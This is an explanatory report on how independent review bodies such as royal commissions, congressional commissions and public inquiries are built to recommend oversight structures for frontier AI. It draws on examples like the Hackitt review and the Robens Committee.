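# Independent review bodies that prepare legislation on AI oversight structures

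## What an independent review body is and what it has to decide

An independent review body is a temporary body that a government or legislature appoints, outside the ordinary chain of ministers and officials, to investigate a question and recommend what the law should be. Examples include Australia's royal commissions and the commission that Congress created after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Some establish what went wrong in a disaster. Others work out, before anyone writes a bill, which agency should regulate an industry, what powers it should have and whom it should answer to.

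That job now needs doing for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that develop them. Lawmakers are closer to agreeing on what these companies should do than on who should make them do it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS of nine state, European, international and industry frameworks up to June 2026, found the same four duties in all of them: write a safety framework, publish it, assess a model's risks and reduce them. But the bills in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, a November 2026 survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, differ on whether to give the leading role to the Secretary of Commerce, the Secretary of Homeland Security, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or an agency that does not yet exist.

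The same gap appeared earlier in Britain. In *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024) reported on an expert meeting about a bill that the UK government was then preparing. They said that whether to create a new frontier regulator or give existing bodies wider powers was outside their scope, but called it a key question for lawmakers.

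In the United States, politicians do not all agree even that government should regulate AI. WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) quoted the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, telling developers in September that they could slow down without the government's help, a day after the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had demanded immediate action by Congress. The parties also disagree, both internally and with each other, about whether federal law should override state AI laws. A review body that assumed federal regulation was needed would therefore skip part of the debate. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) wants a bipartisan commission to start by examining what the federal government's role is and what capabilities it has or lacks, and to make its initial report within six months.

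### Frontier AI and the bodies that oversee it now

Laws on frontier models have to define which models count as frontier, and most American bills do this by the amount of computation used in training. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill of July 2026, covers any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places heavier duties on developers above certain levels of revenue and spending, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The number of operations is fairly easy to check, but it only indirectly measures what a model can do. The European Union sets a lower threshold, and CSIS notes that the EU can also designate smaller models if they pose a systemic risk.

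In early December 2026, no federal statute made any American agency the regulator of frontier AI. The closest to one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST within the Commerce Department. CAISI evaluates models before release under agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. But Baird points out that NIST builds consensus standards and is not a regulator. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* also reported in June that CAISI lacked formal authorisation from Congress.

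The White House has kept to voluntary arrangements. Its executive order of 2 June provides for up to 30 days of government access to certain models before release and, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*, does not authorise compulsory licensing. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord the heads of leading AI companies signed with President Trump in September is also voluntary. Where the federal government has used binding power, it has relied on rules from another field. On 12 June it issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using two of Anthropic's models, according to CSIS.

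California, New York and Illinois have approved their own frontier safety laws. Even within one state, more than one body can share oversight. In California, developers report serious incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general sues for penalties.

Britain has no regulator for frontier AI. Its AI Security Institute, a respected tester within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, examines models with the developers' cooperation but has no statutory power over them. Many regulators deal with AI in their own sectors, but the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found in September that no single body co-ordinates them, and called for an AI bill and a new regulator. The EU has gone furthest. Its AI Act of 2024 puts the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, in charge of general-purpose models and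 leaves most other uses of AI to national authorities. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models from August 2026.

### Five choices that make up a regulatory structure

A regulatory structure sets out which bodies regulate, how they divide the powers, who appoints and funds them, and to whom they answer. Five choices largely determine this structure.

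1. One regulator or several? Britain splits the supervision of banks between the Prudential Regulation Authority, which watches their soundness, and the Financial Conduct Authority, which watches how they treat customers.
2. An independent agency or part of a government department? The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stands outside the departments, whereas the Federal Aviation Administration belongs to the Department of Transportation.
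3. Public money, industry money or a mixture? The Financial Conduct Authority lives on fees from the firms it regulates.
4. Power to approve beforehand, or only to penalise afterwards? A drug company needs the Food and Drug Administration's approval before it sells a new medicine, while the Federal Trade Commission pursues a deceptive advertisement once it has run.
5. Who appoints, funds and removes the regulator's heads? The president nominates nuclear commissioners and the Senate confirms them; under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, the Secretary of Commerce alone would appoint the official in charge.

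Politicians often treat these choices as one. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reported that Representative Ro Khanna called in September for a federal AI agency similar to those for nuclear energy and airplanes. The comparison settles the fourth choice, since both regulators license or certify before anyone may operate. It leaves the second open, because the nuclear regulator is an independent commission and the aviation regulator answers to a cabinet secretary. Two legislators could therefore vote for such an agency with quite different institutions in mind.

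The choices also constrain one another. A regulator that must approve models before release needs skilled testers from its first day, and enough money to compete with the companies for them. One that penalises companies after harm occurs can start smaller, but it depends on learning about the harm. Mixed arrangements have their own problems. Under the FRONTIER Act, each of the largest developers would hire a private verifier licensed by a Commerce official, and the verifier might be too lenient with its client. The drafters evidently saw this risk, because the bill also requires the Comptroller General to report every year on the verifiers' independence from the industry.

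Bills tend to describe companies' duties at length and the oversight institution only briefly. The FRONTIER Act gives its new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to make three sets of rules, but only a single line in the definitions establishes the office, as the LessWrong forum post *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office* points out. The text may well change. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that Trahan was reworking the bill, though the changes it lists concern state laws and companies' duties.

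### The kinds of review body

The most formal kind is the commission of inquiry. A government or legislature appoints it, often with legal power to compel evidence. In Britain, a minister can set up an inquiry under the Inquiries Act 2005, and its chair can order people to testify and produce documents. Royal commissions are one type. Australia's have strong powers under a 1902 Act. Britain has stopped appointing them, and its last one, on the House of Lords, reported in 2000.

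A congressional commission is the American counterpart. Congress usually creates it by statute, and party leaders choose many of its members. The bill described in FedScoop's *Warner, Rounds float federal commission to guide AI policymaking* is typical in structure, though it concerns AI's effect on jobs rather than the oversight of models. The commission would include ten members of Congress. The Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House would pick three each, and the two minority leaders two each. Those ten would appoint further members, including outside experts, and four deputy secretaries would sit without a vote. The commission would issue a first report within seven months of the bill's enactment and a final one within thirteen. Such a body is outside the departments but not independent of politics. It need not be independent of the industry either. Baird's proposed commission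 would seat AI developers alongside congressional leaders and outside specialists.

Law commissions are hard to describe as temporary. The Law Commission of England and Wales has existed since 1965, but each of its projects begins with a reference and ends with a report, often with a draft bill attached. Each project therefore functions as a review body. The Commission is good at legal design but, as a small body of lawyers, is less suited to deciding how much power the state should hold over an industry.

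Governments in a hurry, or with a narrower question, often appoint one person with a small staff. After the Grenfell Tower fire of June 2017, for example, the British government asked Dame Judith Hackitt, an engineer, to review building regulations. An expert working group does similar work by committee and usually has no power to compel anyone. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, commissioned one to report on frontier AI policy when he vetoed a safety bill in 2024.

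Several other bodies produce similar-looking reports. A rapid review takes weeks, and officials inside government usually run it, so it draws on what departments already know and rarely produces findings that embarrass them. A standing scientific panel, such as the one that advises the EU's AI Office, has no end date and advises on what models can do and how dangerous they are, but its mandate does not include redesigning the regulator.

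The select committee, a committee of legislators that examines a subject, comes closest to being a review body. The UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights, for example, has up to six members from each House of Parliament and can require written evidence and documents and examine witnesses. Its AI inquiry ran from July 2025 to September 2026, took more than 70 written submissions and held ten oral evidence sessions, which makes it as thorough as many commissions. But its members are sitting politicians who launched the inquiry themselves, and no government had undertaken to wait for the result before drafting a bill. American calls for a select committee on AI also concern a different problem, which is deciding which legislators should write the law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) gives an example of that problem, a 269-page House draft that would have gone to as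 many as eight committees if it had not been split into eleven bills.

A body's name is a poor guide to whether it is an independent review body. The House Commission on Artificial Intelligence and the Innovation Economy, for example, is a group of House Democrats, so it doesn't count as one in this report.

### When the regulator hosts the review

The definition is harder to apply when a regulator houses a body that is reviewing the regulator's own field, as Britain's medicines regulator does with a national commission on AI in healthcare. Such a body is temporary and recommends what the rules should be, but whether it stands outside the departmental chain depends on how much the regulator controls. The body is still independent if the regulator only lends offices and pays salaries, but not if the regulator picks the members, drafts the text and decides whether to publish.

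A more telling test is whether the body could recommend that its host lose powers or be abolished, and publish that recommendation without the host's consent. If its terms of reference allow this, it counts as a fully independent review body. If they cover only how the host should regulate, it may still give independent advice on the rules, but not on regulatory structure, because it cannot question the host's own place in that structure.

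A review body that is organisationally separate can still be led by someone with ties to an organisation its work affects. Hackitt had chaired the Health and Safety Executive until 2016, and the government later put the new building safety regulator inside it. This does not show that her judgement was biased, and her experience was a reason to choose her. But assessing a review's independence requires looking at people's careers as well as the body's formal structure.

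### From referral to commencement

Hackitt's review is also a useful example of how a question becomes a working law, since it went through every stage and led to a new regulator.

1. Referral: a government or legislature hands the question to the review body. Ministers announced Hackitt's review in July 2017.
2. Terms of reference: a document fixes what the body must answer, what it may not reopen, and by when. Hers appeared that August.
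3. Evidence: the body collects submissions, hears witnesses and commissions research. Hackitt published interim findings in December 2017.
4. Report: the body makes its recommendations. Hers came out in May 2018.
5. Government response: ministers state what they accept and what they will do about it. They published an implementation plan in December 2018.
6. Bill: drafters turn the accepted recommendations into legislation and the legislature debates it. A draft bill followed in July 2020, the bill proper in July 2021 and the Act in April 2022.
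7. Commencement: the provisions take effect, often in stages and well after the Act has passed. The main controls on new high-rise buildings began in October 2023.

The review took ten months, and the steps that followed took more than five years. The process was faster in California, where a legislator had already started on a bill. The state's working group reported in June 2025, and Governor Newsom signed a frontier AI law that September, about a year after the veto that started the process.

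Governments also skip stages, and the evidence stage is easy to skimp on. In 2023 Senator Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, held nine closed forums on AI for senators. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) complain in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that the Senate released no comprehensive public record of them, whereas the 9/11 Commission held public hearings even on national security. The two had objected to the closed format at the time, so they are not neutral, and their claim that secrecy contributed to the failure of later bills is hard to test. Still, without a comprehensive record, whoever drafts the bill has to take the forums' conclusions on trust or gather the evidence again.

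The interim period runs from the announcement of a review to the day the new arrangements take effect. In Hackitt's case it lasted more than six years, and for most of that time the old system, which she had judged unfit for purpose, kept approving buildings.

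## Why governments appoint review bodies and how they build them

A government that appoints a review body accepts that existing arrangements will continue for months or years. It may appoint one to gather information, build agreement, bind a later decision, deflect blame or delay the decision. Ministers give the first two reasons in public, and their critics usually suspect the last two. The real motive is hard to establish because one appointment can serve several purposes.

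### The rival explanations

The most obvious reason to appoint a review body is to get information. Legislators have to deal with every subject, while a commission can work on one full time and bring in people who know it. *Congressional Commissions* (2026), a Congressional Research Service overview of the temporary advisory bodies that Congress creates, lists expertise first among their possible benefits. Such a body is useful to a minister when neither the minister nor the ministry's officials know which of two regulatory structures would work better.

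A commission can also produce agreement that legislators could not reach in public. Members from both parties can trade concessions in private, and opponents find it harder to dismiss a report as partisan when both sides have signed it. A commission avoids jurisdictional disputes between committees as well; the House's AI draft could have gone to as many as eight.

*Britain's 'favoured response' to crises* (Critch, 2023) traces the country's modern independent public inquiries to politicians' failure to investigate each other. Early in the twentieth century, a select committee of MPs looked into allegations of government corruption in the Marconi scandal and divided strictly on party lines.

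Legislators sometimes appoint a commission to get a result that they want but that none of them wants to vote for. Most members of Congress could agree that the United States had too many military bases, but nobody wanted to lose one in their own state or district. Five times between 1988 and 2005, Congress had a commission draw up a list of closures that would take effect unless legislators rejected the whole list. Most commissions have no such rule, and their recommendations are not binding.

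Governments may also appoint commissions to avoid blame. A commission lets politicians claim credit for tackling a controversial subject without taking a position on it. They can adopt the report if it proves popular and blame the commission if it doesn't. In *Commission the Truth*, a review of a book on presidential commissions, Holland describes them as at least a temporary shelter from political storms. Michael Heseltine, a former deputy prime minister, was fairly open about this motive when a Commons committee asked him what makes an inquiry successful. According to Critch, he answered that a member of the government starts from the allegations against ministers.

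Finally, ministers may appoint a review body to delay a decision, which the British call kicking a problem into the long grass. The press loses interest, and the decision can wait for another year or another government.

### What the studies can show about motive

In *Blue Ribbons, Black Boxes* (2004), the American political scientist Amy Zegart sorted US presidential commissions by the audience each addressed. Agenda commissions address the public and build support for something the president already wants. Information commissions give officials new facts or ideas. Political constellation commissions bring together groups with a stake in a problem so that they can reach a compromise.

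Her classification usefully corrects the idea that every commission is a way to stall. But it can't rule out that some are, since a president who only wanted to stall would give his commission a respectable purpose too. It also covers only the commissions that presidents created, so it can't show when they considered one and decided against it.

Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2010), in *Reflection in the Shadow of Blame*, dealt with that second problem by including crises that never got an inquiry. He identified 620 of them using British newspapers from 1984 to 2003. Inquiries made up 6.6% of all the cases, and he corrected for their rarity when comparing the two groups. Coders graded how close to central government the blame fell in each case, with private companies and local authorities at the remote end of the scale. He found that short-term blame avoidance, media coverage and the government's popularity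 all strongly influenced the decision to appoint an inquiry.

Governments tend to avoid inquiries into failures they may have to answer for, and may even oppose them, as Sulitzeanu-Kenan wrote in *October 7 Attack Necessitates Establishment of State Commission of Inquiry*, a paper for the Israeli group Zulat. He added that strong public demand makes an inquiry more likely. On this account, ministers think an inquiry into their own conduct is more likely to expose them to blame than to protect them from it.

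It is also doubtful that appointing an inquiry protects ministers from blame. In *If they get it right* (2006), Sulitzeanu-Kenan tested, among other things, whether it makes people hold the minister less responsible. His two online experiments with 474 British citizens did not support the idea. Ministers may still believe it, but a study of voters can't show whether they do.

*Scything the grass* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2007) tested the long-grass theory, which predicts that appointing an inquiry calms the press. It followed newspaper coverage of 40 British events for eight weeks. Of these events, 18 led to a public inquiry and 22 did not. If the theory were right, coverage of the 18 should have fallen faster, but the two groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.23).

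The apparent effect of inquiries on coverage disappeared once he chose comparison events with similar initial coverage. An earlier version of the comparison had seemed to support the theory because ministers tend to appoint inquiries into the biggest stories, which lose the most coverage in the first few weeks whatever ministers do. He suggests that political observers make the same mistake, which would explain why so many of them believe that appointing an inquiry makes a story fade faster.

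This is decent evidence against one version of the theory. But forty events may be too few to detect a modest effect, and eight weeks is short compared with an inquiry that lasts years. More importantly, he measured press coverage rather than how long the government took to act. A minister who appoints an inquiry to avoid legislating before an election could succeed even if press coverage stayed the same.

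A larger limitation of this work on British inquiries, for anyone designing a regulator, is that Sulitzeanu-Kenan studied investigations of past events and deliberately excluded bodies whose main job is to advise on future policy. Hesstvedt and Christiansen (2021), in *The politics of policy inquiry commissions*, note that earlier research on advisory bodies treated them mainly as expert bodies or as corporatist arrangements, in which organised interests such as unions and employers take part in making policy. Where no minister has a disaster to answer for, blame probably matters less and the need for information or agreement matters more, though a serious AI incident could change that quickly.

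A review body appointed for poor reasons can still do good work, so legislators shouldn't make too much of motive. Tama's *Terrorism and National Security Reform* examines what commissions achieve even when they begin with deeply political motives and low expectations, as did one that George W. Bush set up on intelligence in 2004. Legislators can at least control how they build the body.

### Legal basis

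Unlike Britain and Australia, the United States has no standing law for inquiries, according to a paper hosted by the Pat Finucane Centre, a human rights group in Northern Ireland. The Congressional Research Service counted 174 congressional commissions between 1989 and 2025, including some set up only to organise commemorations.

| | UK: Inquiries Act 2005 | Australia: Royal Commissions Act 1902 | US: congressional commissions |
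|---|---|---|---|
| Who creates the body | A minister | The Governor-General, on the government's advice | Congress, usually by a separate statute |
| What it can examine | Events that cause public concern | Almost any matter of federal concern | Whatever the statute specifies |
| Who chooses the members | The minister | The government | Congressional leaders, sometimes with the president |
| Power to compel evidence | Yes | Yes, and it can extend to search warrants | Only if the statute grants it |
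| Deadline | None in the Act | In the document that appoints the commission | Usually in the statute |
| Who receives the report | The minister | The Governor-General | Congress, and usually the president |

The British Act is poorly suited to regulatory design because it allows a minister to set up an inquiry where "particular events have caused, or are capable of causing, public concern". A minister who wanted to use it to decide which agency should regulate frontier AI would have to start from an incident and ask the inquiry to recommend a structure as part of its lessons. Alternatively, the minister could commission a review without statutory powers, as ministers did with Hackitt. The Australian Act avoids this problem because it covers policy questions as well as scandals.

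The American approach lets Congress fit each commission to its task. But because every power is open to negotiation, a commission can end up without powers it needs.

If the legal basis is weak, the people who created the body can close it. Even under the British Act, a minister can end an inquiry before it reports, after consulting the chair and giving Parliament reasons. A commission that Congress creates by statute is safer from the president, because closing it early takes another law, though its funding may still need renewal.

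### Terms of reference

The terms of reference determine what the review body can find. Terms that are too narrow can rule out the best oversight structure before the work starts, and if they are too broad, the body spends its first year deciding what to leave out.

In Britain the minister sets an inquiry's terms of reference after consulting the chair, and can change them later if the public interest requires it. The minister can also stop paying for work that falls outside them. Flinders (2024), in *The New Politics of Public Inquiries*, describes a complaint, at least a century old, that ministers control the terms of reference, the choice of chair and the resources. A minister could use these powers to steer an inquiry without changing its findings.

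In Australia, the government writes a commission's terms into letters patent, the formal document that creates the commission, and can amend them the same way. American commissions get their terms from statute, so the executive can't narrow them alone, but legislators have to agree on the wording in advance. If they compromise on vague wording, they leave their original disagreement to the commission.

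### Chair, members and their interests

A single chair can work quickly and write a consistent report, but the review then depends on one person's judgement and reputation. A larger panel, which Congress usually prefers, brings in more knowledge and more interests. Letting party leaders choose the members makes both parties more likely to accept the report, but the members may repeat the partisan argument that Congress wanted to escape. The Congressional Research Service also reports the criticism that legislators use the seats to return political favors.

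A review body's independence seems to matter most to the public while it is working. According to *Blame avoidance and crisis inquiries*, a review of the research, an inquiry's institutional features make people more willing to accept it as a fair procedure during the investigation. Once the report is out, people can judge the report itself, and those features hardly affect their view, so a distinguished chair can't make up for a poor report.

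Conflict-of-interest rules are difficult to set because the people who know an industry best have often worked in it. The British Act bars anyone with a direct interest in the matter, or a close association with an interested party, unless nobody could reasonably think the connection would affect the inquiry's impartiality. A former employee could therefore serve, but probably not one who still owns shares in the company.

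If a government considers conflicts of interest only after it has announced the members, any dispute over them becomes public. Henry Kissinger, President Bush's first choice to chair the 9/11 Commission, stepped down within weeks rather than disclose his consulting firm's clients. In Australia in 2015, unions objected that Dyson Heydon, who was leading a royal commission on their conduct, had agreed to speak at an event linked to the governing Liberal Party. Heydon himself heard the application for his removal and rejected it. Someone else should have made that ruling, whether or not it was correct.

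Most congressional commissions only reimburse their members' expenses, according to the Congressional Research Service. Those that pay members most commonly use the daily equivalent of a salary of $197,200 a year. Unpaid service costs taxpayers less, but it favours people who have retired or whose employers will lend them, and employers in the industry have an obvious reason to do so.

### Power to compel witnesses and documents

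A review body without legal powers depends on voluntary cooperation. That may be enough if it mainly needs opinions about regulatory structure, which companies and regulators are usually eager to give. It is less likely to get internal documents that show how a company made a safety decision, or a regulator's own record of its failures.

The British inquiry into the Post Office's Horizon computer system began in 2020 without statutory powers, and ministers converted it into a statutory inquiry the following year. An inquiry can also use its powers under the Inquiries Act 2005 against the government. In 2023 the Covid-19 inquiry demanded Boris Johnson's unredacted WhatsApp messages, and the Cabinet Office challenged the demand in court and lost.

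Australia's royal commissions have stronger powers. They can summon witnesses, examine them on oath and, if the letters patent authorise it, apply for search warrants. With some exceptions, witnesses cannot refuse to answer on the ground of self-incrimination, but the law restricts how their answers can later be used against them. This gets more evidence from witnesses but makes any later prosecution somewhat harder.

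American commissions vary most in their power to compel evidence. Congress let the 9/11 Commission issue subpoenas, but only if its chair and vice-chair agreed or six of its ten members voted in favor. Each party had five members, so neither could issue a subpoena alone. Other commissions have had weaker powers. Just Security's *Investigating a Crisis*, which compares six congressional investigatory commissions, lists uncooperative witnesses and inadequate tools to compel them among the common problems.

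In Israel, a minister can appoint a commission that has no authority to obtain the evidence it needs. According to Siboni and Winner, in *A Commission of Inquiry*, the justice minister can later give it the powers of a full state commission, but only if the appointing minister requests it, the government approves and a retired judge chairs the commission. This is a problem when the commission is investigating the government, because it would need the government's consent to use those powers against it.

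### Secretariat and budget

Commissioners are often part-timers, so the secretariat finds the documents, arranges the hearings and usually drafts the report. The 9/11 Commission had 80 full-time paid staff, while some congressional commissions have few or none. Many commissions can borrow officials from federal agencies. These officials know the subject and can start at once, but they will return to careers in the agencies whose future the commission may be deciding.

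A temporary secretariat also has to learn how to run an inquiry, often from scratch. Hansard's *Inquiries Act 2005 Debate* (2018) records Baroness Hamwee quoting the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, which found that two departments had kept none of the promises they had made since 2014 to share good practice and update their guidance. Another speaker had just given a more favourable account, saying that the Cabinet Office had strengthened its support for inquiries and that a cross-departmental group discussed lessons. Six years later, a House of Lords committee still complained that inquiries were "reinventing the wheel", according to UK Parliament's *Lords committee calls for major overhaul of public inquiries* (2024).

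The National Audit Office's *Investigation into government-funded inquiries* (2018) notes that British inquiries are meant to be independent of government but are funded by it. A body that runs short of money therefore has to ask the government for more, possibly while criticising it. Commissions funded by Congress depend on Congress in a similar way. The 9/11 Commission initially received $3 million, and its final budget was about $15 million. It could argue publicly for more money, with the support of victims' families. A commission on regulatory structure would have no comparable supporters, so it would do better to get its full budget at the start.

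### Deadline and publication

Congress has given commissions very different deadlines. The National Commission on the Cost of Higher Education had less than six months to submit its final report, and the Antitrust Modernization Commission had three years or more. The six months that Baird proposes for an initial report on AI is therefore short but has precedent.

A review body with too little time ends up repeating what officials already know, while a deadline that is too long or missing lets costs grow and gives the government a standing excuse for not acting. The 9/11 Commission needed two more months and had to make the awkward request to Congress in an election year. A statute could avoid this by letting the commission extend its own deadline once, by a fixed period.

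Rules on publication are easy to neglect because people assume the report will be published. Under the British Act, the minister publishes the report unless the chair agrees to do so, and whoever publishes it can withhold material for legal reasons or in the public interest. The Australian Act leaves the decision to the government, which normally publishes the report but can keep volumes confidential. In the United States, the main question is who receives the report. The Congressional Research Service notes that if only one branch receives it, the others might be less likely to act.

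A review body needs to publish evidence as well as its report, because if all the evidence stays secret, outsiders can't tell whether the recommendations follow from it. Congressional commissions may hold meetings and hearings in private, and some evidence about AI models would be dangerous to release or commercially sensitive. A body can still publish most of its evidence and explain what it has withheld.

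The body normally dissolves once it has reported. Lord Norton, who chaired the Lords committee, said that an inquiry then relies on others to act and that there may be no action, according to Civil Service World. Partly for this reason, the Nuffield Foundation's *Public inquiries* (2026) proposes a permanent Council of Inquiries that would report to Parliament.

### What inquiries cost and how long they take

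The best British figures come from the National Audit Office, which found that the government had spent at least £239 million on the 26 inquiries that concluded between 2005 and 2018, or about £9 million each. They took 40 months on average. Among ten inquiries the auditors examined in detail, the cheapest cost £0.2 million and the most expensive £24.9 million, according to Public Sector Executive's *Over £200m spent on inquiries with little evidence of learning, NAO reveals* (2018). Lawyers accounted for an average of 36% of the cost.

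Inquiries have since become slower, and their total cost has risen. According to Civil Service World, the House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee reported in September 2024 that inquiries had directly cost the public more than £130 million in 2023–24 alone. It also reported that inquiries that had produced a final report in the previous five years had taken an average of five years. The two sets of inquiries differ, so the rise from 40 months to 60 is only a rough measure of the trend.

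The bill is higher partly because there are more inquiries. Wilson, in the critical newspaper column *Labour is weaponising public inquiries*, counted a record 25 under way or agreed. The Lords committee wanted ministers to set a timescale for inquiries. Its chair said in UK Parliament's *Government response to House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee report* (2025) that the government accepted all of the committee's main recommendations in February 2025. He warned that the details would be the difficult part.

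Congressional commissions cost from several hundred thousand dollars to over $10 million, according to the Congressional Research Service, and some finish within a year. These costs are much lower than the British figures, but the two aren't directly comparable. Many American commissions study a policy question with a small staff, while the British figures come from investigations of particular events, where people who may face blame need lawyers.

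The Grenfell Tower fire better illustrates how much this difference matters, because it led to both kinds of body. Hackitt's review, which examined how the law should regulate buildings, took ten months. The statutory inquiry, which had to establish what happened and who was responsible, published its final report in September 2024, seven years after the fire. A commission that only has to recommend a regulatory structure should plan for a timetable much closer to Hackitt's. If legislators also want it to investigate an AI company's past conduct, they should expect the work to involve lawyers and take years.

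## How a review body chooses between regulatory structures

Most people who give evidence to a review of regulatory structure talk about which institution they want. The existing regulator wants to keep its work, companies would rather deal with officials they know, and campaigners want a new agency. A review body can't weigh these preferences directly, so it has to establish what a regulator would need to do before asking which arrangement of bodies would do it best.

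### The method in six steps

1. List the harms. Each entry should be specific enough to point to a cause. "Ill health at work" is too broad, while "workers inhale dust that damages their lungs years later" suggests that somebody must measure the dust.
2. List the functions needed to control those harms, such as setting standards, approving products, inspecting, investigating accidents and punishing offenders. No agency's name should appear yet.
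3. Map the functions to existing bodies. For each function, the review records who has the legal power to perform it and who has the staff.
4. Find the gaps and the conflicts of duty. A gap is a function that nobody performs. A conflict of duty arises when one body has two jobs that pull against each other. The US Atomic Energy Commission, for instance, both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress abolished it in 1974.
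5. Compare possible structures, including the present one, against stated criteria. The five choices described earlier, such as whether to have one regulator or several, come in here.
6. Test the preferred structure on past failures. The review takes a real disaster and asks what would have gone differently. If the same officials would have had the same information and the same powers, the reorganisation would not have helped.

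A review body should write down its criteria before it looks at structures, since otherwise it can pick criteria that favour the answer it already likes. In practice, reviews go back and forth between the steps. None of the three inquiries below set out its reasoning in these numbered steps, and each did some steps much better than others. They also took very different lengths of time to produce a working system.

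| | Robens Committee | Wallis inquiry | Automated vehicles review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral | May 1970 | May 1996 | 2018 |
| Final report | June 1972 | March 1997 | January 2022 |
| Legislation passed | July 1974 | June 1998 | May 2024 |
| New structure in operation | January 1975 | July 1998 | Full operation planned for 2027 |
| Referral to operation | About 4½ years | About 2 years | About 9 years, if on schedule |

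### Robens and the case for one safety authority

By the mid-1960s, British officials wanted to revise and consolidate the law on safety at work, which Parliament had built up piece by piece since 1802. Sirrs (2016), in *Risk, Responsibility and Robens*, describes how a changing debate about risk, and worries about the economy and industrial relations, turned this administrative aim into a re-examination of the state's role. In May 1970 Barbara Castle, the employment secretary, appointed a seven-member committee under Lord Robens, who chaired the National Coal Board. Five government departments had safety responsibilities, so merging these responsibilities would take work away from some of them.

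Payne (2018) attached the committee's report to *Questions on Notice from EESBC's public hearing*, a letter to a Queensland parliamentary committee. The report starts with the harms of work in Britain, where about 1,000 people died and half a million were injured at work each year. The death rate in factories had fallen from 17.5 per 100,000 workers in the first decade of the century to 4.5 in the 1960s. But the committee could see no clear trend within the 1960s and suspected that the old approach had stopped producing improvements.

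It then mapped the existing system, which had nine groups of statutes with nearly 500 sets of detailed rules under them, seven central inspectorates and more than 1,600 local authorities with enforcement duties. Yet about five million people, including many in hospitals, schools and airports, worked in places that no safety law covered. Other workplaces had too many regulators. A chemical works could come under four Acts and receive visits from several inspectorates. On the railways, the Factory Inspectorate was responsible for signalboxes while local authorities inspected the shops and offices.

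Fragmentation also made the rules hard to change. The Home Office's controls on explosives and petrol needed extending to other dangerous substances, such as ammonium nitrate and liquefied petroleum gas. That would have increased the overlap with factory law, which the Department of Employment administered. A working party from the departments had been studying the problem since 1968 but, as far as the committee knew, had reached no firm conclusions by 1972.

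The committee tested its diagnosis against past failures, and its best-known example was an explosion at Dudgeons Wharf. The fire brigade had been asked about demolishing empty oil tanks there and thought the site might legally count as a factory. A factory inspector visited but wasn't sure whether factory law or the construction regulations applied, so he referred the question to his superior. The question was still unanswered when the explosion happened two weeks later.

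The committee avoided claiming that this legal question had any bearing on the explosion. The case is also weaker evidence for merging inspectorates than it first appears, because the same inspectorate was responsible for both sets of rules. A single comprehensive Act would have helped the inspector more than a move to a merged inspectorate would have.

Other evidence in the Robens report pointed to remedies that had little to do with mergers. In 1966 factory inspectors watched 140 construction sites for six months and recorded 270 reportable accidents, only 50 of which involved a clear breach of the regulations. Stricter enforcement could not have prevented most of the rest. The committee concluded that employers and workers had to take more responsibility for safety themselves, within a framework set by the state.

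The other case concerned a London asbestos firm. Inspectors visited it many times between 1953 and 1968 and successfully prosecuted it once, but apparently never asked a court to order it to fix conditions that they knew were bad. In response, the committee proposed letting inspectors issue improvement notices, so that they could order an employer to fix a fault by a deadline without first going to court, a power they could have used however the inspectorate was organized.

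The committee set four criteria for the new institution. It should be separate and recognisable as the authority on safety at work, and it should run its daily operations without interference. One identifiable person should lead it full time. Employers, workers and others with a stake in safety should help manage it, because the committee thought people accept responsibility for decisions they have had a voice in. The committee used these criteria, along with practical arguments about workload and expertise, to reject several options.

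| Option | Why the committee rejected it |
|---|---|
| Leave mining and farming with separate inspectorates | Many industries had unusual hazards, and factory law already handled several of them through special rules |
| Put the new body inside a government department | It would have no clear identity, and responsibility at the top would stay diffused |
| Put it entirely outside central government | It would spend public money and prepare binding rules, so it needed a link to ministers and Parliament |
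| Separate advice from enforcement | Inspectors could do both without real difficulty |
| Transfer all local authority inspection to the centre | Offices, shops and railway premises alone came to over 750,000 sites |

The fourth rejection is the least well argued. Committee members had met officials from New York State, which ran advice and enforcement as separate programmes. They still dismissed the idea of two organisations as "neither desirable nor practicable" and gave little evidence.

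The committee chose a national Authority for Safety and Health at Work with its own staff and budget. A minister would appoint its board, give broad policy directions and lay its proposed rules before Parliament. The board would make decisions rather than only advise, because the existing advisory committees had rarely met and achieved little.

Deciding what to include in the authority was harder. The committee's rule was that control should stay in one place when dangers to workers and to the public came from the same technical source. One example was a lead smelter at Avonmouth, which raised fears for both its workers and the surrounding area. The committee therefore included the inspectors of industrial air pollution but left out those who dealt with radioactive waste, because waste disposal depended more on what local authorities and water boards knew.

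### From the Robens report to the Health and Safety Executive

The employment secretary, Maurice Macmillan, announced the report's publication on 19 July (Hansard, 1972). Nine months later, according to Hansard's *Safety and Health*, the government had received responses from nearly 100 organisations and hoped to legislate in the 1973–74 session. One MP complained that the government had already had ample time to consult. The Health and Safety at Work Act passed in July 1974, after a change of government, and split the proposed authority in two. A Health and Safety Commission, with members from employers, unions and local government, made policy, and the Health and Safety Executive ran the inspectorates from January 1975.

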